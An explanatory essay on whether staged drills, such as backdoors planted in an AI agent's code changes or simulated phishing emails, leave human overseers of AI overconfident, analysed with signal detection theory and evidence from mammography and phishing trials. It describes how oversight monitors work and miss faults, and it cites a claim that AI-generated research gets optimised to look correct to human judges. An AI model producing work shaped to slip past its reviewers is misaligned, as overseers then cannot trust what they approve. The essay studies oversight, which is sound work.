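# Whether passing staged attack drills makes human overseers of AI overconfident

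## Overseers, staged drills and calibrated confidence

A human overseer of AI checks an AI system's outputs or actions and can reject or stop them. Some organisations test their overseers with staged drills, simulating an attack or planting an error (also called a seeded error) in material that someone is about to review, to see whether anyone catches it. Because the organisers know where the planted error is, they can score whether reviewers caught it, which is seldom possible with the mistakes an AI system makes by itself.

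Staged attack drills may leave human overseers of AI more confident in their checking than they should be. Suppose an engineer reviews code changes from an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own. The security team plants a backdoor, a hidden way into the software, in one of the changes. The engineer spots it and rejects the change, then gets a message explaining that the flaw was a test and that they passed. The next change looks much like the others, and the engineer reads it a little faster and approves it. That may be reasonable, since the engineer has learned something true about their own ability, and has also learned that the most alarming thing they saw that week came from a colleague and not from the AI. But a single catch is weak evidence, and the planted backdoor may have been easier to see than a real one.

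### The overseer's job and the rarity of real failures

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as one or more people monitoring a system's operation and output, and intervening when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. In one of its examples, a radiologist checks an AI tool's reading of a head scan and overrides the reading when it is wrong. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Most drills test only the monitoring, so an engineer who notices a backdoor but has no authority to block the change would pass many of them.

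In software, AI already produces far more work than people can read. Anthropic's AI model Claude writes more than 90% of the code that the company merges, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. Automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Ordinary software firms have a milder version of the same problem. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders reported in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026), 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey. It measured confidence but not detection, so it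 cannot show whether the respondents' confidence or doubt was justified.

The obvious measure of how good overseers are would be their field detection rate, the share of real errors or attacks they catch in ordinary work. This rate is hard to measure because serious failures are rare and missed ones often stay unknown. In March 2026, OpenAI disclosed results from five months of monitoring its internal coding agents. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported tens of millions of monitored sessions, about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none of the highest severity. Many of the 1,000 came from staff who were deliberately provoking the system. Pistillo and colleagues describe a series of real incidents at all the leading AI companies since then, but an individual reviewer may still go a long time without encountering one. A reviewer with no known misses in a year may be excellent, may have had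 nothing to catch, or may have missed a failure that no one has found yet.

A drill avoids both obstacles because the organisers decide how many faults it contains. They can therefore compute a drill pass rate, the share of planted errors or simulated attacks that overseers catch. This rate may differ from the field detection rate.

Reviewers' attention also drifts when the share of items that are faulty, which psychologists call the prevalence, is low. "Our brains just aren't good at finding a one-in-a-million error," Patrick Hall of the George Washington University School of Business said in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*. Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) recount an example in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*. Shortly before the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot,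 the company's then-president tested the system and wrote that he had become "so comfortable under Autopilot" that he missed his exits while busy with emails and calls. Their main concern is automation bias, a closely related tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to miss what it fails to flag, without checking. It produces errors of commission, such as merging a bad fix because the AI proposed it, and errors of omission, such as passing a bad change because the AI monitor raised no alarm.

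The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found both complacency and automation bias in naive and expert participants. It concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training or instructions do not prevent automation bias. These findings give reason to doubt that drills will cure the problem, though practice with a system that works differs from encountering one that fails.

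### Hits, false alarms and the criterion

An overseer who rejects everything will pass every drill, so a pass rate means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of sound items that the overseer wrongly flags. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology about telling signals from noise, combines the two figures. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs, and separates how well they can detect errors from how ready they are to report them.

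The measure of detection ability is sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime":

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of faulty items that the overseer flags. The function z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. d' measures how well the overseer can tell faulty items from sound ones. If d' is zero, the overseer flags both kinds equally often, which is no better than guessing.

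Suppose Ana rejects 80% of faulty changes and 10% of sound ones. Her d' is 0.84 + 1.28, or 2.12. Ben rejects 95% of faulty changes and 32% of sound ones, and his d' is almost the same. Ben would do better in any drill that counts only catches, even though he is no better than Ana at telling faulty changes from sound ones. They differ in their criterion, which is how much evidence a person demands before flagging an item. The usual formula is c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], which gives about 0.2 for Ana and −0.6 for Ben. A lower c means the person needs less evidence to reject a change.

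An intervention can change d' without changing c, or the reverse. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study in which the overseers are language models, gives two hypotheses about the effect of attaching a longer record of an AI's working to its recommendation. The record might make flaws harder to see, which would lower d', or it might make the overseer quicker to reject, which would shift c and raise false alarms on correct work. Similarly, people who catch more planted errors after a month of drills may have learned what faults look like, or they may only have become quicker to report errors.

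There is also a right amount of jumpiness, and it depends on prevalence. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give the standard formula for it in the setting of checking AI work:

β* = [P(sound) ÷ P(faulty)] × [(value of a correct approval + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a catch + cost of a miss)]

The overseer should flag an item when the evidence is at least β* times as probable for a faulty item as for a sound one. Suppose Ana is reviewing changes, and a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm. For simplicity, this example ignores the value of correct answers. In a drill session where one change in ten is faulty, there are nine sound changes for each faulty one, so β* is 9 ÷ 100, or 0.09. If the evidence follows the usual bell curves, her best policy is to reject about 99% of the faulty changes and slightly more than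 half of the sound ones. In ordinary work, where perhaps one change in a thousand is faulty, β* rises to about 10. She should then reject under 2% of sound changes, and she will catch only about 49% of the faulty ones.

Her ability to tell flawed code from sound code is the same in both settings. Real reviewers don't use this formula, and they may adjust by less than the amount it gives. Still, it shows that a drill pass rate can be double the field detection rate without any cheating, fatigue or loss of skill. Scattering a few planted errors through thousands of ordinary items largely avoids the problem, because it hardly changes the prevalence of errors.

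It also matters whether a drill is open, so that the overseer knows it is a test, or blind, so that it looks like ordinary work. Pistillo and colleagues, who recommend tests with planted flaws, concede that such tests plausibly overstate real detection because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. Keeping a test blind can be difficult. When Peh and colleagues instructed an AI model to state a falsehood about the test materials, it refused and sometimes explained why, which revealed the planned error. They now have a program insert the errors after the model has replied.

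### Calibration and overconfidence

Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. A reviewer who is 90% sure about each of a hundred verdicts is well calibrated if about ninety of them are correct. An overseer is overconfident when their confidence in detection exceeds their field detection rate. For example, an overconfident engineer might believe they would catch nine backdoors in ten when they would catch five in real work.

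A reviewer's confidence in a verdict is different from their confidence that they can detect faults, and only the second bears on whether oversight works. If one change in a thousand is faulty, a reviewer who approves everything unread can be 99.9% sure of each approval and be perfectly calibrated, yet catch nothing. This complicates a sensible suggestion by the consultant Leigh Coney in the American Banker article. He would have reviewers record confidence scores before and after they verify an AI's work, and treat high confidence with low accuracy as a sign of complacency. The check works if accuracy is measured on items that are actually faulty. When faults are rare, accuracy averaged over all items will be high for almost any reviewer.

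### Three beliefs that one drill can change

In discussions of drills, "confidence" may refer to any of three beliefs. The first is the overseer's trust in the AI, meaning how seldom they expect its work to be faulty. The second is the overseer's confidence in their own checking. The third is the organisation's confidence in its review layer, meaning the share of faults that managers, and sometimes regulators or customers, believe the whole arrangement stops. Kahn and colleagues make similar distinctions in their account of automation bias, listing people's trust in themselves alongside their trust in the system and treating the organisation as a separate level.

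One drill can push these beliefs in different directions. Suppose the security team plants ten backdoors in a department's review queue over a month and the engineers catch nine. At the debriefing everyone sees how innocent a malicious change can look, and the engineers trust the AI less. Those who made the catches also become more confident that they can spot backdoors. Management records the 90% catch rate and cites it a few weeks later when it decides to let the agents merge more code with less review.

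A staged drill need not lower trust in the AI. A reviewer who learns that the security team planted the flaw may correctly conclude that it was no evidence of how the AI itself behaves. The effect on actual checking is hard to predict, because lower trust in the AI is a reason to read more closely, while reviewers' higher confidence in their own ability to spot flaws may lead them to skim. An experiment that records only how long people spend on each item cannot separate these two effects.

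The organisation's belief needs separate attention because the people who hold it usually don't do the checking. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. A good drill result could strengthen that illusion. Companies also have growing reasons to want such results. Langer, Lazar and Baum, in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a choice between checklists, which are simple but possibly ineffective, and empirical tests, which take a lot of resources. A drill looks like a way to test empirically with fewer resources. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes telling the public how well people can oversee AI agents' actions, so such figures will shape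 outsiders' confidence too.

### Training, alertness and measurement

Organisations run drills for three purposes that are hard to combine. A training drill is meant to teach people what faults look like, so it needs prompt feedback and can use clear examples. A drill that keeps people alert gives them something to find when they might otherwise find nothing for months, so it needs to be frequent and unpredictable. A drill that measures their performance needs faults that resemble real ones in kind, difficulty and rarity. It also needs to count false alarms, because a test that scores only hits rewards suspicion. Peh and colleagues, whose institute is developing a commercial test of skill with AI, therefore place true but surprising statements beside the planted errors. They model those errors on types that published studies find common in machine-written summaries, such as claims with no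 basis in the source.

Problems arise when an organisation runs a drill for one purpose but interprets the result as if it served another. Clear examples teach well but inflate scores. Frequent planted errors keep reviewers alert, but the pass rate then reflects work with more errors than reviewers see the rest of the year. Prompt feedback helps people learn, but it also gives them a personal success rate based on faults that someone chose. Coney advises injecting errors into AI outputs, tracking who catches them and sharing the results anonymously with the team. This is an efficient way to train reviewers, keep them alert and test them at once, but it leaves unclear what the resulting percentage measures.

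### Two opposing expectations

There are decent reasons to expect that catching planted errors leaves overseers, and the organisations that rely on them, more confident than their detection of real failures warrants. People who pass a test are right to become more confident, but few will allow for the planted errors being easier to spot and more frequent than real ones, or for having known they were being tested. They also get little correction afterwards, because they seldom learn of the real failures they missed.

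One could just as naturally expect staged drills to make overseers more vigilant. An overseer who has never seen the system fail has little reason to look hard for faults. A staged failure makes the possibility vivid and shows what a fault looks like. If the overseer misses it, they get a warning and no harm is done. Researchers have tested this idea directly by staging automation failures during operator training.

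Both expectations could be right, because drills could make people warier of the machine and also too sure of themselves. To find overconfidence, a study has to measure confidence and detection in the same people, ideally before and after the drill and on faults that the drill did not rehearse. It needs both measures because detection may improve as much as confidence does, and people who miss many faults may know how many they miss.

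## How much a passed drill proves

An engineer who catches all twenty backdoors in a drill has a pass rate of 100%, but their field detection rate may be far lower. Luck, an unrepresentative choice of faults, a temporary increase in readiness to flag, and recognition of the test can each raise the pass rate above the field rate. Lopsided feedback, by contrast, distorts reviewers' beliefs about their ability without changing the ability itself.

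### Twenty catches out of twenty

Suppose a reviewer catches each planted error with probability p, and each catch is independent of the others. The chance of catching all twenty is then p²⁰. Someone whose true rate is 90% would manage a perfect score about 12% of the time, and someone at 80% about 1% of the time. To see which rates a perfect score makes implausible, statisticians find the value of p at which it would happen only one time in twenty:

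p²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.86

A reviewer who catches all twenty planted errors in a drill could still plausibly be someone who misses one in seven, because the one-sided 95% lower bound on the catch rate is about 86%. The bound is only 55% after five straight catches and 74% after ten. It takes 59 straight catches to reach 95%, and 299 to reach 99%.

Surgeons face the same problem when they report that an operation has had no complications so far. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend a shortcut. After n cases without a complication, the true complication rate could still be as high as about 3/n. They give the rule for n above 30, but it is already close at 20. For twenty drills without a miss, it gives an upper limit of 15% on the miss rate, and the exact limit is 14%.

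The lower bound is a cautious figure. A best guess also requires a prior, which is what one believed about the detection rate before the drill. With a uniform prior, which treats every detection rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the average estimate after twenty catches is 21/22, or about 95%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that such "uninformative" priors are usually unrealistic and that the choice of prior matters a great deal when one outcome has never occurred.

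There is some evidence for choosing a better starting estimate. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. A manager might start from 44% and count that figure as ten earlier observations, though the choice of ten is a judgment call. Twenty straight catches would then raise the estimate to about 81%, well short of 95%.

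Small samples inflate the high scores that people notice, but not the average across a department, because luck lowers some scores and raises others. If fifty reviewers each have a true rate of 86%, two or three of them will catch twenty out of twenty by chance. A security team that puts those few in charge of the riskiest code has chosen them because they were lucky, not because they were more skilled. The calculation also assumes that the twenty trials are independent. If the team planted twenty versions of one trick, a reviewer who knows the trick will catch them all, so a perfect score is closer to evidence from a single trial.

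### Faults the drill left out

More planted errors will shrink the role of luck, but they won't help if they are the wrong errors. As an illustration, suppose reviewers catch 95% of the types of attack that the security team uses in drills and 30% of other types. If 60% of real attacks are of the drilled types, the field detection rate is:

0.60 × 95% + 0.40 × 30% = 69%

The drill pass rate of 95% overstates the field rate of 69% by 26 points. A larger drill would not correct this, because planting 1,000 errors would only narrow the margin of error around 95% to under 1.5 points. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, note that planted errors measure detection only of the types that someone planted. They recommend naming the types that reviewers must be able to catch and then planting those.

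The real mix of attacks may also change in response to the reviewers. An attacker who learns which tricks reviewers miss will use them more often, and if all attacks become undrilled types, detection falls to 30%. Something similar could happen without an attacker. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training on human feedback optimises AI-generated research to look correct to human judges, so the remaining errors are likely to be ones that human reviewers miss. It also predicts that AI agents will make "alien mistakes", unlike those people make on the same task. A security engineer inventing plausible flaws will tend to think of human ones. The paper predicts this difference rather than measuring it, but the prediction is a reason to doubt that errors invented by people resemble the errors that matter.

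Difficulty matters as much as type. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 29% of planted errors when the AI's rating was off by two points, 41% when it was off by three and 55% when it was off by four. An organiser could nearly double the pass rate by planting only four-point errors instead of only two-point ones.

Choosing the right difficulty for a drill is hard, even for someone trying to be fair. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewing systems. The first set was so basic that the AI models quickly reached the top of the scale. Litvak then made the errors subtler, partly by deleting information whose absence a careful reader would notice. The best system caught 71, and the seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. Litvak says that nobody knows how common each kind of error is in published papers.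 The reviewers were machines, but the organiser of a drill for people also has to choose between an easy set and a hard one, with little evidence of which is closer to real work.

Litvak considers a partial remedy. If reviewers catch only 10% of planted errors of a certain type, one could estimate the total number of real errors of that type by multiplying the number they find by ten, and weight the drill accordingly. The method fails for types that no reviewer catches, because there is no count to multiply.

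### A temporary readiness to flag

Ana, the reviewer in the earlier example, had good reason to flag less when faults became rare. Reviewers may also flag less outside drills because false alarms cause them more trouble there. Colleagues expect reviewers to question a few good changes during a drill, but in an ordinary week a reviewer who rejects one sound change in five holds up the release.

The formula for d', rearranged as z(hit rate) = d' + z(false-alarm rate), gives the size of the effect. For example, a reviewer with a d' of 2 who tolerates 20% false alarms has a z(hit rate) of 2 − 0.84 = 1.16, so they catch about 88% of faults. If they tolerate only 2% false alarms, their z(hit rate) falls to 2 − 2.05 = −0.05, and they catch about 48%.

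People doing the same job differ widely in how readily they raise an alarm. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, studied airport screeners whose X-ray machines sometimes inserted an image of a fictional weapon into a real bag. Among 333 cabin-baggage screeners, the alarm rate on bags without an inserted weapon ranged from 0% to 19%. A few of those alarms may have been for real prohibited items, which the software did not record separately, but Hofer and Schwaninger attribute the spread to differences in how readily screeners flag a bag.

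A drill with feedback can shift the criterion too. In *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms* (2021), Trieu, Lewis and colleagues gave 25 radiologists in Vietnam 60 mammograms to read, showed them their mistakes, and then gave them another 60. Their hit rate on cancer cases was 11.4% higher in the second set, but they correctly cleared 18.5% fewer of the healthy cases, and a standard measure of how well they separated cancer from healthy tissue fell by 5.4%. A different measure, which gives credit for marking the right spot, rose by 11%, so they may have learned something about where to look. The second set was harder and contained other kinds of cancer, so the changes can't be attributed to the feedback. The study did not measure the radiologists' confidence.

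Measuring false alarms accurately takes more test items than most organisers would guess. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound items estimates d', a measure of how well someone tells the two apart, with a standard error of about 0.25. If someone catches half of all faults at a 5% false-alarm rate, their true catch rate at that false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 69%. Raising the number of sound items to 400 cuts the standard error to 0.16.

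### Recognising the test

Reviewers sometimes realise that a change is a test, perhaps because it arrives at an odd hour from an unknown account or because a colleague mentions having seen the same one. Suppose reviewers recognise half of the planted errors as tests and catch all of those, but catch only 70% of the rest. They catch 85% of errors in the drill (50% + 0.5 × 70%), but only 70% of real errors, which lack these clues.

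During an announced drill month, reviewers may read everything more carefully and catch more real faults too, at least until the month ends. Researchers can use covert tests at airports and blind tests in forensic laboratories to measure how much people's behaviour changes when they know about a test.

Knowing about a test doesn't always improve performance. In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) found that radiologists, on average, read the same mammograms better in the clinic than in a later laboratory experiment. One possible explanation is that no patient depended on the laboratory reading. An engineer who recognises a planted backdoor as harmless may likewise put less effort into it, so recognition could raise or lower a drill score. Organisers therefore can't treat the score on a drill that people know about as an upper limit on field performance.

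### Misses that stay hidden

The security team always reveals the errors it planted, including the ones reviewers missed, but nobody does this for real errors. Suppose an engineer encounters ten real errors in a year and catches five. One of the five misses later causes an outage and is discovered, while the other four stay hidden. As far as the engineer knows, they have caught five out of six, or 83%. The security team then plants twenty fairly easy errors, and the engineer catches nineteen. The known record is now 24 out of 26, or 92%, but the engineer's detection rate for real errors is still 50%. The record also looks more trustworthy because it rests on four times as many cases.

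The same feedback would have helped if the planted errors had been harder. If the engineer had caught only ten of the twenty, the known record would have dropped to 15 out of 26, or 58%, which is much closer to the truth. Revealing the planted errors is therefore harmless in itself, but it inflates confidence when they are easier to catch than real errors and real misses stay hidden.

Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) give a general account of such mistakes in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*. They distinguish the setting where people learn from the setting where they apply what they learned, and they call a learning environment "wicked" when the two differ systematically, for example because some cases are missing from the first. People tend to assume that the settings match, and even someone who knows that cases are missing may have no clear way to correct for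 them. The engineer above could know that some misses stay hidden and still not know whether there are one or forty.

Experiments confirm that selective feedback can change confidence by itself. In *Distorted learning from local metacognition supports transdiagnostic underconfidence*, Katyal, Huys and colleagues (2025) asked 508 people in two experiments to do simple visual tasks, such as judging which of two kinds of berry was more numerous. The software adjusted the difficulty so that everyone got about 71% right. In each feedback block of forty trials, a fictional auditor truthfully revealed about ten results. In some blocks about nine were correct answers, and in others about nine were errors. People rated their overall performance higher after the mostly positive feedback and lower after the mostly negative feedback, although their accuracy was the same.

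Katyal and colleagues measured both confidence and performance, which few studies of drills do. Their participants were members of the public, not professional reviewers. The feedback had little or no effect on how sure people felt about individual answers during those blocks, but it changed their overall estimate of how well they were doing. An engineer who concludes that they are good at spotting backdoors is making the same kind of overall estimate.

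A smaller experiment suggests that complete feedback reduces overconfidence. In *Contextual influence on confidence judgments in human reinforcement learning*, 18 people learned by trial and error which options were better. When they were choosing between possible gains and saw only the chosen option's result, their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 14 points. When they also saw the rejected option's result, the gap was 2.5 points. But when they were trying to avoid losses, the gap was under two points even with incomplete feedback, so incomplete feedback alone was not enough to cause overconfidence.

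### What an overestimate costs

Bayes' rule shows what happens when an organisation believes a 95% pass rate and the field detection rate is 69%. The probability that an approved item is faulty is:

P(faulty | approved) = [P(faulty) × miss rate] ÷ [P(faulty) × miss rate + P(sound) × (1 − false-alarm rate)]

Suppose 1% of items are faulty and reviewers wrongly reject 5% of sound ones. If reviewers catch 95% of faulty items, about 0.05% of the items they approve will be faulty (0.0005 ÷ 0.9410). If they catch 69%, the share rises to about 0.33% (0.0031 ÷ 0.9436).

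Both figures are small, and a reviewer would hardly notice the difference, because more than 99.6% of approvals are correct either way. The difference matters more to whoever has to deal with the failures. Among 100,000 changes, 1,000 would be faulty. Managers who trust the drill would expect 50 to get through, but 310 would. If they then decide that the review is good enough to handle twice as many changes, they will expect 100 faulty approvals and get 620. A review that catches 69% of faulty changes is still worth having, since without it all 1,000 would get through.

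A forecast of how many faults will get through should use the average estimate, adjusted for the mix of real faults, rather than the lower bound of 86%. The lower bound is suited to judging whether a reviewer meets a minimum standard. Winkler and colleagues warn against using cautious bounds in this kind of calculation, with an example from Smith's family. His newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the cautious upper limit for the false-positive rate, 3/13,000, gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while using the average estimate, which took expert knowledge into account, gave 5.3%. The cautious limit made a serious illness look less likely.

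### How much a pass should raise confidence

A pass is evidence of skill to the extent that a good reviewer is more likely to achieve it than a poor one. A manager might think a new reviewer is equally likely to be someone who catches 90% of faults or someone who catches only 60%. After the reviewer catches one planted fault, the probability that they are the better kind rises from 50% to 60%. After five catches in a row, it is 88%. But if the planted faults are so obvious that both kinds of reviewer would catch 98% of them, even twenty catches in a row leave the probability at 50%.

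Hofer and Schwaninger studied airport cabin-baggage screeners who were tested with a standard library of weapon images, and nearly all of them scored very high. Their hit rates on odd and even days correlated at only 0.33 over seven months, so a screener's score was a poor guide to how the same screener would score on other days. For 74 hold-baggage screeners tested with a harder library, the correlation was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six. The two systems differed in other ways, but Hofer and Schwaninger consider the easy images a likely cause of the low correlation.

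The earlier numbers can show how much of an engineer's added confidence a passed drill justifies. Suppose an engineer has no idea how well they detect the drilled types of attack, so their average estimate is 50%, and would catch 30% of the other types. With the same 60/40 mix of drilled and other types, a reasonable estimate of their field detection rate is 42%. They then catch all twenty attacks in the drill. Their estimate should rise to about 95% for the drilled types and about 69% for the field, so the drill justifies an increase of 27 points. If the engineer now expects to catch 95% of real attacks, the other 26 points are unjustified. This assumes that practice on the drilled types did not improve detection of the others. If it did, more of the increase is justified, but only a test on unfamiliar types can show that.

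Mammography offers the best evidence on whether test scores predict real work, and supports some increase in confidence. *test set mammography data can reasonably describe actual clinical reporting* found moderate agreement between radiologists' readings in the clinic and under test conditions. The values were 0.69 to 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, close to the 0.77 for other readers who repeated an identical test. *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* followed 41 readers and found that those who caught a larger share of the cancers in a test set tended to make larger gains in real cancer detection, with a correlation of 0.69. Readers who wrongly flagged more healthy cases on the test also tended to gain more, so some of the improvement may have come from a lower threshold for flagging a case. Miglioretti and colleagues (2017),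 in *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set*, describe the earlier evidence as inconsistent, possibly because the studies were small and used different kinds of test sets. None of this work shows what the readers concluded from their scores.

### Drills harder than real attacks

A drill can also leave reviewers less confident than they should be. If the security team plants only unfamiliar attacks, the same reviewers, who catch 95% of familiar attacks and 30% of unfamiliar ones, will have a pass rate of 30%, although their field detection rate is still 69%. A reviewer who mistakes the drill score for the field rate will be underconfident by 39 points. They may start rejecting sound changes to be safe or pass every decision to a senior colleague, and managers may pay for a second layer of review that they don't need.

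Feedback on hard cases lowers confidence, but sometimes in judgments that were correct. *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* compared medical residents who did and did not receive feedback on their diagnoses. Both groups were slightly overconfident overall, and feedback did not clearly change this. In an exploratory analysis, feedback made residents more underconfident about the cases they had diagnosed correctly but did not reduce their overconfidence about the ones they got wrong.

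In an experiment described in *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?*, people answered five general-knowledge questions hard enough to hold average accuracy to about 50%, and half of them then learned how they had done. On the next thirty questions, those who had received feedback were less overconfident than the rest. They had started out too sure of themselves, so the bad news brought their confidence closer to their actual accuracy. The same bad news would mislead a reviewer whose confidence already matches their field detection rate, unless the organiser explained how much harder the planted errors were than real ones.

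## Simulated phishing emails sent to employees

Phishing emails trick people into clicking a harmful link, opening an infected attachment or typing a password into a fake website. Many employers send staff harmless imitations to see who falls for them. Researchers have tested these simulations in randomised trials with thousands of employees each, so they are a good place to look for overconfidence caused by staged drills.

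In a typical campaign, the security team picks a lure, a false story that gives the reader a reason to click, such as an expiring password or a parcel delivery. Software sends the email and logs who clicks, who enters a password and who reports the message as suspicious. Anyone who falls for it lands on a web page that explains the test and points out the signs they missed. Security professionals call this embedded training. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes a year-long programme in which employees got up to ten different emails and had to take a course when they failed. The organisers split staff into 30 groups, partly to make colleagues less likely to warn one another.

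Unlike the engineer who was told they had passed after rejecting a planted backdoor, an employee who ignores a fake parcel notice usually hears nothing and may never learn that there was a test. Employees may also ignore an email without recognising it as phishing. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 campaigns that a large research university ran between 2016 and 2020. Employees clicked on 12.5% of the emails and reported 5.6%. In the campaigns that tracked opens, employees opened only 35% of the emails, so most of those who "passed" had probably never looked at the message. The logs don't record how employees treat genuine emails, so they can't be used to calculate a false-alarm rate.

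### A training page that increased clicking

Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months from July 2019. The company worked in logistics, finance, transport and IT, and its staff ranged from field workers to accountants. Each participant received eight simulated phishing emails at random times. A randomly chosen half saw a training page if they did something dangerous, such as entering a password on the fake website. The page, written by a specialist vendor, had tips, a video and quizzes, but reading it was optional. The other half saw no page and were not told that the email was a test.

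The half with the training page clicked 3,593 times, and the half without it clicked 3,087 times. Each half received about 59,000 emails, so the click rates were roughly 6.1% and 5.2%. The gap in dangerous actions was wider, with 2,730 in the training half and 2,155 in the other. The number of repeat clickers is especially informative because the page could influence people only after a first mistake. In the training half, 801 people clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the other half.

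The extra risk was less than one percentage point per email, but training is supposed to lower it. A short warning banner above the email had a much larger effect. Participants who saw a banner clicked 1,427 times, while an equally large group without warnings clicked 3,964 times.

### The evidence for a "false sense of security"

To look for an explanation, Lain and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 1,000 randomly chosen participants after the trial, and 151 completed it. Among respondents who remembered the training page, 43% chose the answer that seeing it had made them feel safe because the organisation was protecting them online. Asked how their attitude had changed, 40% chose the answer that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Lain and colleagues suggest that a false sense of security may be one reason for the extra clicks. They do not say whether people mistook the page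 for protection from a real attack or trusted the IT department too much.

This is weak evidence that employees were overconfident about spotting phishing. The trial measured behaviour well, but it did not measure employees' confidence in their own ability. The questions were about feeling protected by the company, and a person can feel protected while knowing that they are bad at spotting phishing. The equivalent for someone reviewing an AI's work would be trusting the company's automated monitors to catch whatever they miss. The answers were also anonymous, so nobody could check whether the people who felt safe were the ones who clicked again.

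In a later study, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024), some of the same researchers sent three simulated phishing emails over six weeks to 4,554 employees of a Swiss company, then interviewed 25 volunteers. Some had misunderstood the exercise, including one who thought the training page was a feature IT had built to protect staff. Others believed that real phishing hardly ever reached their work inbox, that most of what they saw was a test, and that failing a test had few consequences for them. One interviewee, who had failed two of the three tests, was sure they had never received a real phishing email at work. Another claimed to have opened two emails despite being completely sure they were bad.

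These interviews are the most direct evidence that phishing drills can create false confidence, and they fit the worry that overseers will come to assume that anything alarming is a test. But 20 of the 25 interviewees had failed at least two tests, so the interviews provide little evidence about how passing affects people. The 25 had also volunteered, out of about 200 people the company invited, so the interviews can show that a belief exists but not how common it is.

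Hydari and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from behaviour alone. They estimate that clicking on one simulated email, and seeing the training page that follows, raises the chance of clicking on the next by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. In the analysis behind the higher estimate, the effect was 8.0 points for people who spent at least 20 seconds on the page and 6.9 points for people who left within ten seconds or let it time out. They call this "emboldening", meaning that people learn from a friendly page with no penalty that clicking is safe.

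The researchers did not ask anyone how safe clicking felt, though, and other explanations are possible. Those who read training pages may be people who read whatever a link opens, and the statistical adjustments may not fully remove that difference. Every click also led to a page, so the data cannot separate the effect of the page from the effect of the click.

### The trial at UC San Diego Health

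Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed an eight-month trial in 2023 at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. The trial's 19,789 employees received about one simulated phishing email a month. The organisers randomly divided them into five groups of nearly 4,000. In four groups, employees who clicked saw a training page that was either static or interactive, and either generic or tailored to the email. Employees in the control group who clicked saw an ordinary error page that didn't mention phishing.

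Ho and colleagues found that training helped only slightly. The odds of clicking were 9.5% lower in the training groups than in the control group, after adjusting for the lure, the month and each person's earlier failures. The average failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower. They also found no relation between clicking and how recently someone had completed the hospital's mandatory annual security course.

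More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Employees who had completed at least one interactive session had 19% lower odds of failing later than those who had seen interactive training without finishing it. Each additional completed session with static pages was associated with 18.5% higher odds of failing. Neither figure isolates the training's effect, because employees chose whether to finish and only those who failed repeatedly could complete several sessions. The trial did not measure confidence, so it can't show whether the static pages made anyone complacent.

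The result for static training resembles that of the earlier trial by Lain and colleagues, whose training page was also largely static. The two trials found overall effects in opposite directions, but both effects were smaller than two percentage points.

The spacing of the emails may explain part of the disagreement. In a 2024 study, Lain and colleagues sent three emails in six weeks and found a clearer benefit. Among employees who failed at least one test, 7.9% of the control group (about ten people) fell for all three, compared with 0.7% (about one person) of those who saw a training page. A third group got only an email warning them that another failure would mean mandatory training, and 1.5% of them fell for all three.

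Lain and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the reminder rather than the content, because a bare warning worked about as well as a lesson. The effect of a reminder wears off, which would explain why emails two weeks apart helped, monthly emails helped a little, and eight emails spread over 15 months did not help. The three studies differ in many other ways, so this is only a plausible explanation. If it is right, the drills mostly make employees more alert for a while, and an employee who mistakes this for a lasting skill will be overconfident a few months later.

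### Easy and hard lures

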